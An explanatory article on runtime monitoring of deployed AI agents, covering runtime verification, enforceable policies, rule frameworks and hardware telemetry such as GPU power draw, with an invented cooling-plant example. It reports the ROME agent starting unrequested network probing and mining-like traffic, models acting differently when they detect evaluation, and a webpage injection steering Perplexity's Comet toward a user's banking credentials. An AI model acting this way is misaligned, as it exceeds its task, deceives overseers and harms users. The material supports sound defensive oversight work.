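# Monitoring deployed AI systems with sensors and runtime monitors

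## What it means to monitor a deployed AI system

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what the system does in real use, judging whether that behaviour is acceptable, and stepping in when it is not. Operators of ordinary software have long done something similar. The newer difficulty is that many AI systems are now agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, software or machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models because agents act, with direct effects on their environment and on the systems they connect to. An agent's wrong command may reach equipment such as a valve, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer goes to a reader, who may ignore it.

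Some writers frame the problem as securing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can. People disagree about whether any current system qualifies, but the engineering problem already exists for the agents that companies run today.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system after it enters at least partial working use. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale impacts are. Runtime monitoring is narrower. A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while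 it operates and checks whether its behaviour is acceptable, ideally soon enough for someone to intervene. Runtime monitoring mostly concerns function, infrastructure and security.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing models before release is useful, but a general-purpose agent will meet situations that no test contained. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) consider an agent with a perfect reliability score on balanced, unbiased test data, which they admit is impossible in practice. They argue that even this agent could fail because of its environment. A chess program faces fixed rules, but an agent that must play any board game faces rules its developers never saw. Tests capture only a limited snapshot of such an environment, which can change after the tests are done.

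Testing can also miss rare faults, even in familiar situations. Rao and colleagues point out that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to different behaviour on different runs. Suppose a fault appears at random in one out of 10,000 sessions, where a session is one continuous piece of work by an agent. The chance of missing the fault in *n* test sessions is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 90% for 1,000 sessions and 37% for 10,000. A tester needs roughly 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

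This arithmetic assumes that test sessions resemble live ones, which is doubtful. Rao and colleagues cite cases of models detecting that they were being evaluated, so those models may behave differently in use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), many risks also become apparent only in the specific setting where an agent works, and they keep changing as the agent adapts to new tasks.

One alternative to monitoring agents is to restrict them, by limiting their tools and confining each one to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that restrictions matter, but that relying on them alone assumes one can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures one can't predict. This seems mostly right, but it makes the contrast too sharp, because many monitors check rules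 written in advance and so depend on foresight as much as a sandbox does. Monitoring adds a record of events that no rule covers and a chance to notice that a restriction has stopped working.

Developers still need to test the AI systems they monitor. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a necessary layer of validation that does not replace the evidence developers gather before and after it.

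### The loop borrowed from the Internet of Things

The proposal to monitor AI with sensors is modeled on the Internet of Things (IoT), which connects sensors and actuators (devices, such as motors or valves, that change something physical) over a network. *Networks of 'Things'* (Voas, 2016) describes IoT as sensing, computing, communication and actuation, and breaks it into five building blocks. NIST illustrates them with a light that switches itself off in an empty living room. Two motion detectors are the sensors. A communication channel (Wi-Fi) carries their readings to an aggregator, which is software that condenses raw data into something usable. The aggregator runs on cloud computing, an example of what Voas calls an external utility. Finally, a decision trigger, in effect an if-then rule, turns off the light.

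The same loop maps onto an AI agent as follows.

| Stage | Living-room light | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Two motion detectors | Power meters, network counters, logs of the agent's tool use |
| Transmit | Wi-Fi | A stream of measurements and records to the monitor |
| Analyse | Aggregator software in the cloud | A runtime monitor that compares the record with rules or with past behaviour |
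| Act | A trigger switches the light off | Pause the agent, undo a step, call a person, or hand over to a simpler controller |

Voas restricts the word "sensor" to physical devices. For AI systems, it is more useful to call any source of measurements about the system a sensor, including power meters, network counters and software logs, because an agent that works purely through software may leave most of the evidence of its activity in logs, with little for physical sensors to measure.

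**Transmit.** Telemetry is the stream of measurements and records from a system to its monitors. It can fail even when the rest of the system works. Voas warns that an unreliable channel can make working sensors appear to be failing, so an operator who sees a gap in the telemetry can't tell straight away whether the agent, the sensor or the network caused it.

A monitor analyses the trace, the time-ordered record of what a system did in one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that many failures are hidden in an agent's final output but visible in its trajectory (another word for the trace), including incorrect reasoning, infinite loops and failure to use available tools.

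*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives an algorithm for this stage. The monitor observes one event, appends it to the trace, and evaluates every safety property against the whole trace so far. If the agent has violated a property, the monitor intervenes by pausing the agent, rolling back its work or escalating to a person, and it logs the violation. If the verdict is inconclusive, the monitor increments a watchdog counter for that property and continues. Checking the whole trace catches harmful combinations of actions, such as closing three valves in turn when closing any one of them would have been harmless. A verdict can be inconclusive because the agent is still partway through a task. For example, the rule "reopen the valve after flushing the filter" is neither kept nor broken while the flush is under way.

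**Act.** Voas observes that a decision trigger can feed its output back into the network, which turns a one-way flow into a continuous loop. Pausing an agent, for example, changes the next batch of telemetry. This stage is probably the least developed of the four. Rao and colleagues recorded a complaint at workshops NIST held in 2025 that nobody had a clear plan for what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. Speed also matters. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

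The analogy with the living room is weakest at the analysis stage, because a programmer can write "nobody is in the room" as a single condition but can't do the same for "the agent is behaving acceptably". A monitor therefore looks for anomalies, which are observations that depart from a stated rule or a learned pattern of normal behaviour. An anomaly need not be harmful, and Flehmig and colleagues build their framework around this distinction. Its first layer flags inputs unlike those the agent learned from. Its second layer exposes the agent's internal operations so that a human operator can tell a failure from a successful adaptation to something new.

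### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of securing AGI with sensors does not seem to come from any single work. The publisher's description of *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Security*, a 2025 Springer volume by El Hajjami, Kaushik and Khan, uses similar wording, listing "the application of smart technologies for securing AGI systems" among the book's topics. But none of the book's 17 chapter titles mentions monitoring AGI with sensors. They range from cybersecurity challenges in AGI development to plant disease detection and heart disease prediction.

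The substance of AI monitoring comes from older and more practical fields. Runtime verification, a branch of software engineering, contributed the technique of checking a running program against written properties. Intrusion detection contributed experience with volume. Srikumar and Nguyen note that companies had decades to build shared tools and expertise for spotting intruders as their operations moved online. Industrial safety contributed the practice of keeping a human operator and a fallback ready, and Flehmig and colleagues end their framework with it.

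The AI laboratories are the fourth source. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. The first line of defence is to train the model not to pursue unintended goals. The second, in case the training fails, is to use access controls and monitoring, as computer security does with an untrusted insider. Laboratories now apply this kind of layered monitoring to their internal agents.

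These lines of work remain separate. *Beyond Component Testing* finds that most papers on monitoring specify a local safeguard, and that none of the work it reviews supplies a full stack connecting requirements, simulation, runtime evidence and records fit for an audit. Someone building a monitoring system today therefore has to assemble it from parts.

When sensors monitor a deployed AI system, the AI's conduct is in doubt. A search for "AGI" and "sensors" will mostly turn up the reverse arrangement, in which AI monitors sensor data. For example, *Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in the Internet of Things (IoT)* (Dou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes machine learning that predicts breakdowns from the sensor data of industrial equipment, and that finds anomalies in IoT data streams to detect cyberattacks or faulty machines. In these common and useful applications, the people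 in charge trust the AI and doubt the machinery.

A single plant can use AI to monitor sensors and another system to monitor the AI. Flehmig and colleagues imagine an agent that checks sensor data from a liquid-hydrogen fuelling process for signs of a leak, alerts an operator and starts the ventilation. Their framework monitors the agent. If the agent and the framework share a gas detector, a fault in that detector can cause errors in both.

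### An invented example: the cooling plant

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An agent runs the cooling plant of a data hall whose servers draw 1 megawatt (MW) of electricity. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which water carries away through pumps and valves that the agent controls. The agent also writes its own maintenance scripts, short programs that flush a filter or recalibrate a valve. It works in 10,000 sessions a day, an average of one every 8.6 seconds, and one of those 10,000 is truly abnormal.

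The plant also has a simple, well-tested fallback controller that takes over when the monitor rejects the AI's actions. It may waste energy, but its designers can state in advance everything it will do.

The example deliberately includes both physical and software activity. A flow meter can confirm that a pump sped up but can't detect what a script did to a file, while a log of the scripts would record the file change and miss the pump's response. Coverage is the share of the system's activity that at least one monitor detects, and it would be low in a plant that had only flow meters.

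Three more measures describe how well a monitor classifies what it sees. The detection rate is the share of abnormal sessions that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal sessions (in this plant, the other 9,999) that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real. With one abnormal session a day, the daily detection rate is either zero or 100%, so an operator would need staged tests or months of records to estimate the underlying rate.

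### Four causes that can look alike

Suppose an alarm goes off in the cooling plant at three in the morning, because one of the agent's scripts has contacted an address outside the company. There are at least four explanations:

- *Malfunction.* The script has a bug and the address is simply wrong.
- *Outside compromise.* An intruder has taken over the agent's account, or planted instructions in a document that the agent read.
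- *Misuse by a user.* A technician with valid access told the agent to send the data out, for private reasons.
- *Unrequested pursuit.* The agent did something that nobody asked for and that its task did not need.

The entry in the network log may be identical in all four cases.

Shah and colleagues use similar but not identical categories. They distinguish misuse, where a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm; misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; and mistakes, where the system does not realise that its actions will cause harm. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Their example of a mistake, which would fit the cooling plant well, is an agent that runs a power grid and causes an outage by overloading a transmission line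 that it does not know needs maintenance. They group risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent because each group needs different remedies, but they note that real cases will mix the groups.

That is a sensible way to choose remedies, but it helps a monitor much less, since telemetry records actions and not intentions. Malfunction and unrequested pursuit are probably the hardest pair to separate, because in both the trace contains commands that no user gave. The distinction that Shah and colleagues draw between them depends on what the system knew, in a sense of "know" that they call very expansive.

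An agent compromised from outside can also appear to be pursuing a goal its user didn't request. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a case in which text hidden in a webpage directed Comet, Perplexity's agent, to a user's banking site to extract the user's credentials. A monitor could not have found the cause without a record of what the agent had read. In misuse, by contrast, the agent may faithfully follow a valid user's instructions, and the request is the only abnormal thing in the trace.

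The best documented case of such confusion comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the development of ROME, a model for agents that write and run code. The incident happened during training, not after release, but the monitoring problem was the same. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The firewall had not been installed to supervise an AI model, and the team at first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as a misconfigured network control or an outside break-in.

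The violations kept recurring, with no clear pattern in time. The team then matched the firewall's timestamps against its system telemetry and the traces of the training runs, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The model's logs showed the agent initiating those calls. Two further checks ruled out the more ordinary readings: the task prompts had not requested the behaviour, and the tasks did not require it. (METR and Redwood Research investigated a later case, the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.)

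Those two checks are a workable test for unrequested pursuit that doesn't depend on what the agent knew. They don't fully rule out a mistake, and they only work if somebody has kept the prompts and the traces. The ROME team could not have distinguished its own agent from an intruder using the firewall's alerts alone.

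## Deciding what counts as abnormal behaviour

ROME's developers worked out what counted as abnormal after the firewall alerts had arrived. An operator who wants a monitor to intervene has to define abnormal behaviour beforehand, in terms the monitor can measure. A monitor can't compare a sensor reading with "the agent might starve the servers of cooling water", even though an engineer would understand the hazard from that description.

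### From a hazard to a condition

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, lists five things a builder should specify for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. This detail is needed because detecting an anomaly achieves little if the response comes too late to intervene safely.

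One hazard in the invented cooling plant arises when the agent closes the main valve to flush a filter. A standby pump should keep water moving through a bypass in the meantime, but if that pump is off, the water stops.

| Part | Entry for the cooling plant |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The standby pump is running whenever the agent closes the main valve |
| Signal and update rate | The agent's valve commands, as it issues them; the pump's speed, once a second |
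| Threshold | A close command arrives while the pump turns at under 80% of its normal speed, or while the latest pump reading is more than three seconds old |
| Response and deadline | Block the command; if the valve has already moved, start reopening it within 30 seconds |
| Authority | An automatic interlock blocks or reopens the valve; the shift engineer confirms the cause and decides when the agent may close valves again |

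The deadline depends on how fast the water heats up and how long the valve takes to reopen. Suppose 2,400 litres of water sit beside the servers when the flow stops. One megawatt warms that much water by about 0.1 °C per second (1,000,000 watts divided by 2,400 kg × 4,186 joules per kg per degree). If the servers tolerate a rise of 12 °C, the plant has two minutes. The valve takes one minute to reopen, so reopening has to begin within 60 seconds, and a 30-second deadline leaves 30 seconds to spare. In practice, an engineer would want more margin, because the heat won't spread evenly and some servers will overheat before the two minutes are up.

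The same time limit determines how often the monitor needs new readings. With a limit of 30 seconds, taking one reading per second adds little delay. If a plant uploaded its pump readings every five minutes, even a perfectly accurate monitor would usually detect problems too late.

The limit on old readings deals with gaps in the telemetry. Since a gap alone isn't enough to identify its cause, this condition treats every gap as a stopped pump. As a result, a network fault will block some harmless valve commands. The survey recommends that builders specify how a monitor behaves when it fails, and it lists stale information as one such failure.

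The monitor also needs the pump reading because it can't detect the danger from the command alone. Closing the valve is routine maintenance on most days. The same command can have different physical consequences depending on the state of the system, which the survey calls the action-consequence gap.

To guard against the same hazard, a builder could instead require that the flow past the servers never fall below 24 litres per second, which is roughly what it takes to remove 1 MW of heat if the water warms by 10 °C. This condition covers every cause of lost flow, including those unrelated to the agent, such as a burst pipe. But it gives no warning until the water has slowed, whereas the valve condition can stop the agent before the flow drops. I expect most plants to need both conditions.

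### Checking a rule against a trace

Runtime verification gives a builder's condition an exact meaning. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) describes the field as techniques for checking whether one execution of a system satisfies or violates a stated property. A monitor can do this online, while the system runs, or offline, from a recording.

A trace is a sequence of steps, and each step is the set of basic statements that are true at that moment. Three steps from the plant might be {valve open, pump off}, {valve open, pump on}, then {valve closed, pump on}. A property divides all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

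Runtime verification suits AI agents because it needs no description of how the system works inside. Model checking, an older, related method, examines every possible execution in advance, so it needs a precise model of the system. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* points out that model checking for multi-agent systems assumes well-defined transition functions (exact rules for how each state leads to the next), which agents built on language models lack. Runtime verification checks only the current execution, so it also works on black boxes, as Bauer and colleagues note.

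The difficulty is that a monitor sees only the beginning of a trace. Their solution is to use three verdicts. For a trace so far *u* and a property *φ*, the verdict is:

- satisfied, if every possible continuation of *u* satisfies *φ*;
- violated, if no possible continuation of *u* satisfies *φ*;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

One example is a program that must not start a new thread (a parallel strand of work) until it has finished initialising. If a thread starts first, the verdict is "violated", and nothing the program does later can change that. If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is permanently "satisfied". Until either happens, the verdict is "inconclusive". A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report success or failure during this period, and either would mislead the operator.

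Bauer and colleagues also show how to build the monitor automatically. The builder writes the property as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. An algorithm then translates the formula into a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. The machine reports a violation or a satisfaction as soon as the events so far are enough to determine it. In the worst case, the machine's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but almost all the monitors they built for a standard collection of specification patterns had under 100 states and transitions.

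### Three rules for the cooling plant

Suppose the agent can issue overrides, which are commands that suspend an automatic setting, for example to hold a valve in one position during maintenance. The operator considers three rules:

1. The agent never closes a valve while its standby pump is off.
2. The agent clears every override within 10 minutes.
3. The agent eventually clears every override.

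In temporal logic, **G** means "at every step from now on" and **F** means "at this step or some later one". The rules become:

1. **G** ¬(close ∧ pump off)
2. **G** (override → **F**≤10 min clear)
3. **G** (override → **F** clear)

The monitor detects a violation of the valve rule immediately. If the pump is off at step 40 and the agent closes the valve at step 41, the verdict becomes "violated" at step 41.

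If the agent sets an override at 14:00 and hasn't cleared it by 14:09, the verdict on the 10-minute rule is still inconclusive, because the agent has a minute left. The verdict changes to "violated" if the agent misses the deadline. Rules about clock time need a timed version of the logic, and Bauer and colleagues give a more complicated construction for it.

No finite trace can violate the "eventually" rule, because the agent could still clear the override after 14:10, or even a year later. No finite trace can satisfy the rule either, because the agent could always set another override and leave it. The monitor will therefore return "inconclusive" for as long as it runs.

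The valve rule and the 10-minute rule are safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it starts with a finite segment after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The term doesn't refer to how serious the harm is, so "the agent never writes a log entry in capitals" is also a safety property. The "eventually" rule is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the rule.

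A property is monitorable after a given trace if the monitor could still reach a definite verdict later on. The "eventually" rule fails this test from the first step. Liveness doesn't always rule out monitoring, however. "The agent eventually clears override number 17" is a liveness property too, and the monitor can report "satisfied" as soon as the agent clears that override. Bauer and colleagues show that the monitorable properties include more than the safety properties and their mirror image, the properties that a finite trace can conclusively satisfy. (Limits on what any algorithm can compute are a separate problem.)

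Under these definitions, a monitor can never give the valve rule the verdict "satisfied", because the agent might break it tomorrow. Even after a year without a violation, the verdict is still "inconclusive". For such a rule, a dashboard can accurately show "no violation so far", but not a green "satisfied" light.

The other consequence is that an operator who cares about an "eventually" rule has to replace it. The operator can add a deadline, as in the 10-minute rule, or require that no override remains open when a session ends, if the telemetry marks the end of each session. The operator has to choose the length of the deadline, because it can't be derived from logic. If 10 minutes is too short, the monitor will flag an 11-minute override that did no harm.

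### What a monitor can prevent

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms, such as firewalls and operating system access controls, that watch a system's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the steps taken so far. It can't allow steps that break the policy on the assumption that later steps will bring the system back into compliance, because the system might stop before taking them.

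There are even some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider's example is a policy that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing. If the policy counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the count runs out.

The plant's 10-minute rule has this problem. If the monitor detects at minute nine that an override is still open and pauses the agent, and only the agent can clear overrides, the pause guarantees a violation. To enforce the rule, the monitor must be able to clear the override itself or hand the valve to the fallback controller. The valve rule is much easier to enforce because the monitor only has to block one command, as long as it receives the command before it reaches the valve.

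Small differences in wording can change what a rule covers. The rule "the agent never closes a valve while its standby pump is off" applies only at the moment of closing. If the pump fails five minutes later, the agent hasn't broken the rule, but the servers are in the same danger. The operator could instead write "no valve is ever closed while its standby pump is off", which covers the later failure. But the monitor can't prevent a pump from failing, so it can only react afterwards.

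Schneider's simplest example prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. He points out that this rule works as intended only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system. In the plant, a direct command, a step in a maintenance script, or an engineer with a wrench might close the valve. A position sensor on the valve detects all three, but only after the valve has begun to move. A builder who defines "close" by listing commands gets an earlier signal but has to keep the list complete.

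In Schneider's theory, several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so a builder can write many small rules instead of one large one. A monitor that enforces a strict policy also enforces any looser version of it, so a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property. For example, an agent that is switched off will never close a valve at the wrong time. A count of violations therefore means little unless the operator also counts the useful work that the monitor blocked.

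### Why "the agent means no harm" is not a property of the trace

People often most want to know whether an agent means harm, but a rule about the observed trace can't capture this. A property, as defined above, sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable, so it gives two agents the same verdict if they produce the same trace. For example, the plant's script that contacted an outside address could contain a typing error or be an attempt to smuggle out data. Both can leave identical records, so no rule about those records can distinguish them.

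Schneider describes a policy that can't be checked by looking at a single run. Whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values the second variable would take in other possible runs. Intent seems to work in much the same way. To say that an agent meant to smuggle out data is, at least in part, to say that it would have tried another route if the first had failed, but the trace contains only the route it took.

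If the operator adds the model's written reasoning or its internal numerical state to the trace, they can distinguish cases that look identical in a thinner trace. A complete record of the internal state might in principle contain whatever makes the model's intentions what they are. But the builder would still need a formula that picks out harmful intent in that record, and there is no agreed formula. Such evidence is valuable because it can make an explanation more or less likely, but it does not produce the definite verdicts of runtime verification.

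In practice, an operator can replace the question about intent with a stricter rule about conduct. Schneider notes that execution monitors which claim to prevent information flow do something similar, because they enforce a different policy that implies the absence of the flow. In the plant, the operator might forbid the agent's scripts from contacting any outside address. That rule blocks a leak by this route whatever the agent intended, but it also blocks a script that tries to download a legitimate update. *Beyond Component Testing* recommends a similar approach for goals such as "use tools safely" and "escalate appropriately", which it describes as partial, contextual and extended over time. Because nobody can test such goals as simple input-output requirements, it calls for runtime constraints, evidence from scenarios and contracts that limit the agent's autonomy.

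### Rule-based monitors for AI agents

Several groups have applied these ideas to agents built on language models. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* applies them most directly, with a loop that checks every property after every event. It derives its rules from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. For a compliance agent at a financial firm, the rules include a list of permitted actions (flagging suspicious activity, filing reports, escalating), which excludes approving loans and executing trades. They also prohibit, for example, telling a customer that the firm has filed a suspicious-activity report about them.

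The paper's sample temporal rule shows how easy it is to write a rule that a monitor can't check. It requires the agent to eventually file a currency transaction report whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000. The paper labels this a safety property, but it has the same form as the plant's "eventually" rule. An agent could neglect to file for years and the verdict would stay inconclusive. The loop's watchdog counter would keep rising, but the published algorithm sets no limit at which it triggers an alarm. A limit would give the rule a deadline that a monitor could check. The paper's experiments concern its method of generating test scenarios before release, so they don't show how well the loop performs on a live agent.

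*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader framework, developed at Barclays and Columbia University, that combines rule checking with permissions, drift detection and containment. Its conformance engine compiles each rule into a finite-state machine. A rule can match particular events, require them in a certain order, and set a time limit. In one example, an agent starts a bank transfer and the machine enters a "pending approval" state. If a manager approves the transfer within 60 seconds, the machine accepts. Otherwise it reports a violation. As with the 10-minute rule, the violation appears only at the deadline, so the bank needs to hold the transfer while approval is pending to prevent an unapproved payment.

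The engine takes little compute to run. The work per event grows in proportion to the number of active rules, and the designers typically limit each rule to fewer than 10 events, partly so that people can audit it. They also claim that late events may cause the engine to miss violations but never to report false ones. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer example. If the manager approves in time but a network delay holds up the record, the 60 seconds will expire and the engine will report a violation that didn't occur.

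Wang and colleagues tested the whole framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations. Two alternatives built from existing monitoring tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%. There are several reasons not to expect the same results in a real deployment.

- *Everything in the test was simulated.* Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the governance logs and judged the outcomes. The judges worked from separate prompts and didn't see the answer labels, but models from one family may share blind spots.
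- *The comparison tools received less information.* They did not get MI9's records of "cognitive" events, such as an agent revising its goal, and Wang and colleagues say that most violations originate in such events. The gap may therefore reflect better telemetry more than better rules.
- *The reported false-positive rate, 0.0121%, does not measure false alarms on normal work.* It divides false positives by all detections, which makes it the complement of precision. The generator also designed its traces to contain violations, whereas almost every session in the cooling plant is normal.

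The most informative result may be that MI9 blocked 57.8% of attempted violations while they were under way, far more than the alternatives (11.6% and 2.0%) but well below its detection rate. Even in simulation, it detected many violations that it didn't prevent. Wang and colleagues call for validation in live systems and warn that opaque interfaces may hide the internal agent steps that the framework needs to monitor.

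*AgentSpec* (2025) focuses on the language used to write the rules. Each rule has a triggering event, one or more conditions, and an enforcement action. For example, when an agent is about to execute a financial transaction and the amount exceeds a threshold, the system asks the user to confirm. The framework covers agents that run code, embodied agents, and autonomous driving. The valve rule fits this format. Its trigger is a close command, its condition is that the standby pump is off, and its enforcement action is to block the command.

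*AgentSpec* also allows a rule to respond by having the agent examine its own conduct. That could catch an honest mistake, but it returns the decision to the model that the rule was meant to constrain, so I would not rely on it for a serious hazard. Compared with the five-part condition, an AgentSpec rule's trigger, condition and action cover only the signal, the threshold and the response. A builder would still have to decide how fresh the data must be, how quickly the action must take effect, and who can lift the block afterwards.

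### Do written rules miss new failures?

People can only write rules for failures they have thought of. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue more generally in *Safe AI* that many AI systems work in an open context, an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. This creates what they call a semantic gap between intended and specified behaviour.

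I think the objection is correct, but it applies less to some rules than others. A rule can describe a cause, such as closing a valve while a pump is off, or an outcome, such as too little water reaching the servers. Outcome rules catch failures whose causes nobody foresaw. Rueß and Burton use a version of this idea for emergency braking. They define a set of known safe states and require that the system's actions never lead out of that set. The firewall in the ROME case is a real example, because its rules concerned network traffic regardless of what caused it.

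Rules can also count events that are harmless individually. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning, longer task times and frequent interventions by safety filters as signs that a system's safety margin is shrinking, even when no single event is a failure. Operators can use a rule to flag an agent after its fifth blocked command in an hour without knowing why the commands were bad, but someone has to justify the threshold of five.

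Where a rule does apply, it has advantages that are hard to get any other way. Checking it takes little computation, since most of the monitors that Bauer and colleagues built were tiny. An engineer who gets an alarm can see which rule the agent broke and at which step. If the telemetry is right, a verdict of "violated" means that the agent definitely broke the rule. The engineer may still decide that the violation was harmless, which is a reason to revise the rule.

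Rules miss a harm that nobody listed if it happens through steps that no rule forbids or counts. The only sign of such a failure, if there is one, will be that the session looks unlike earlier ones. Detecting that requires a model of normal behaviour learned from past sessions.

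## Using physical and hardware sensors

A learned model of normal behaviour can only be as good as the measurements behind it. Physical and hardware sensors provide the measurements that depend least on an AI system's own software. They record, for example, the electricity that the chips draw, the data that leaves the building, and the movement of the equipment that the AI controls. Permission to edit log files doesn't let an agent alter the current in a power cable. The drawback is that measuring current gives the operator only very indirect evidence of what the agent is doing and whether it should be doing it.

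| Signal | Where the sensor sits | Sampling rate | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Meter on a building, rack or server; clamp on a chip's supply cable; the chip's own reading | Building: 2–20 per second. Chip: 1 per second. Clamp: 200,000 to 10 million per second | How hard the chips are working, and often at what type of work | Who started the work, and why |
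| Temperature | On the chip, in the room, in the cooling water | Chip: 1 per second. Room: every 30 seconds | Sustained heavy load; cooling faults | Short bursts of work, because heat builds up slowly |
| Network volume and destination | Network cards, switches, or a tap on the outside link | Counters: every few seconds. Taps: every packet, or a sample | How much data left, when, and for which address | The content of encrypted traffic; work that sends nothing |
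| Processor performance counters | Inside the processor | From a few per second to one set for each small program | The mix of calculation and memory use | The purpose of the calculation |
| Electromagnetic emission | Coil or antenna near a chip or cable | Thousands to millions per second, or more | Changes in how a program runs | Which of many crowded chips caused the signal |
| Device location | Satellite receiver, or a server that times the device's replies | Satellite: 1 per second. Timing: on request | Whether equipment has moved | What the equipment is computing |
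| Robot position | Encoders in the joints; cameras | 100–1,000 per second | Where an arm went, and how fast | Whether the task called for the movement |
| Flow | Meter on a pipe | About 1 per second | Whether water is moving | Which command or fault changed the flow |
| Human proximity | Laser scanner, light curtain or camera | 10–50 per second | A person inside a danger zone | People hidden behind an obstacle |

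The rates for network counters, emissions, location, robots and plant are typical engineering values, and they differ between products.

An operator can roughly locate a chip that has no satellite receiver by timing its replies to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. This can rule out another continent, but it is too imprecise to distinguish between neighbouring buildings.

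### Recognising a workload by its power draw

Most recent experiments try to distinguish training, which adjusts a model's parameters, from inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. The researchers mostly intend these methods for international agreements. But an operator can also use them on its own agents, because a server that should only run an agent has no reason to train a model or to mine cryptocurrency, which the traffic in the ROME case suggested was happening.

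Training follows a recognisable pattern. In each step, the chip runs the model on a batch of examples (the forward pass), works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and then changes the parameters (the optimiser update). Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update is the phase that most distinguishes training. The chip spends that phase mainly waiting for memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

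Researchers clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the type that runs most large AI models. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at 10 million readings per second, while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested only on models that were not in its training data. It used features based mainly on the signal's frequencies, not its overall strength. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings per second. The conditions were favourable, however, because each trace contained one workload repeating in a loop on one chip.

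GPUs also have built-in sensors, which need no installation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these sensors once per second, including those for power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Their classifier separated training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Its precision was 97.4%, but 62% of the runs were training, and precision would be much lower on a server that almost never trains anything.

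The classifier's accuracy consistently exceeded 90% when the researchers fitted it on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they fitted it on a consumer GPU and tested it on data-centre GPUs. An operator who buys a new type of chip should therefore expect to collect new data. The built-in readings also pass through software on the monitored machine, so an operator can trust them only as much as that software. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not depend on that software, but someone with physical access must install and maintain it.

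Both classifiers learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead modelled normal behaviour, which suits an operator who can't list every abnormal workload in advance. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted the model only to recordings of permitted activity: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor scores each five-second window by how much it differs from those recordings. A new window starts every second, and an alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

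On a separate day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had placed within permitted inference. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, and the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a hall with 1,000 such chips would have about 2,700 false alarms a day. The experiment also used a small model, with 168 million parameters.

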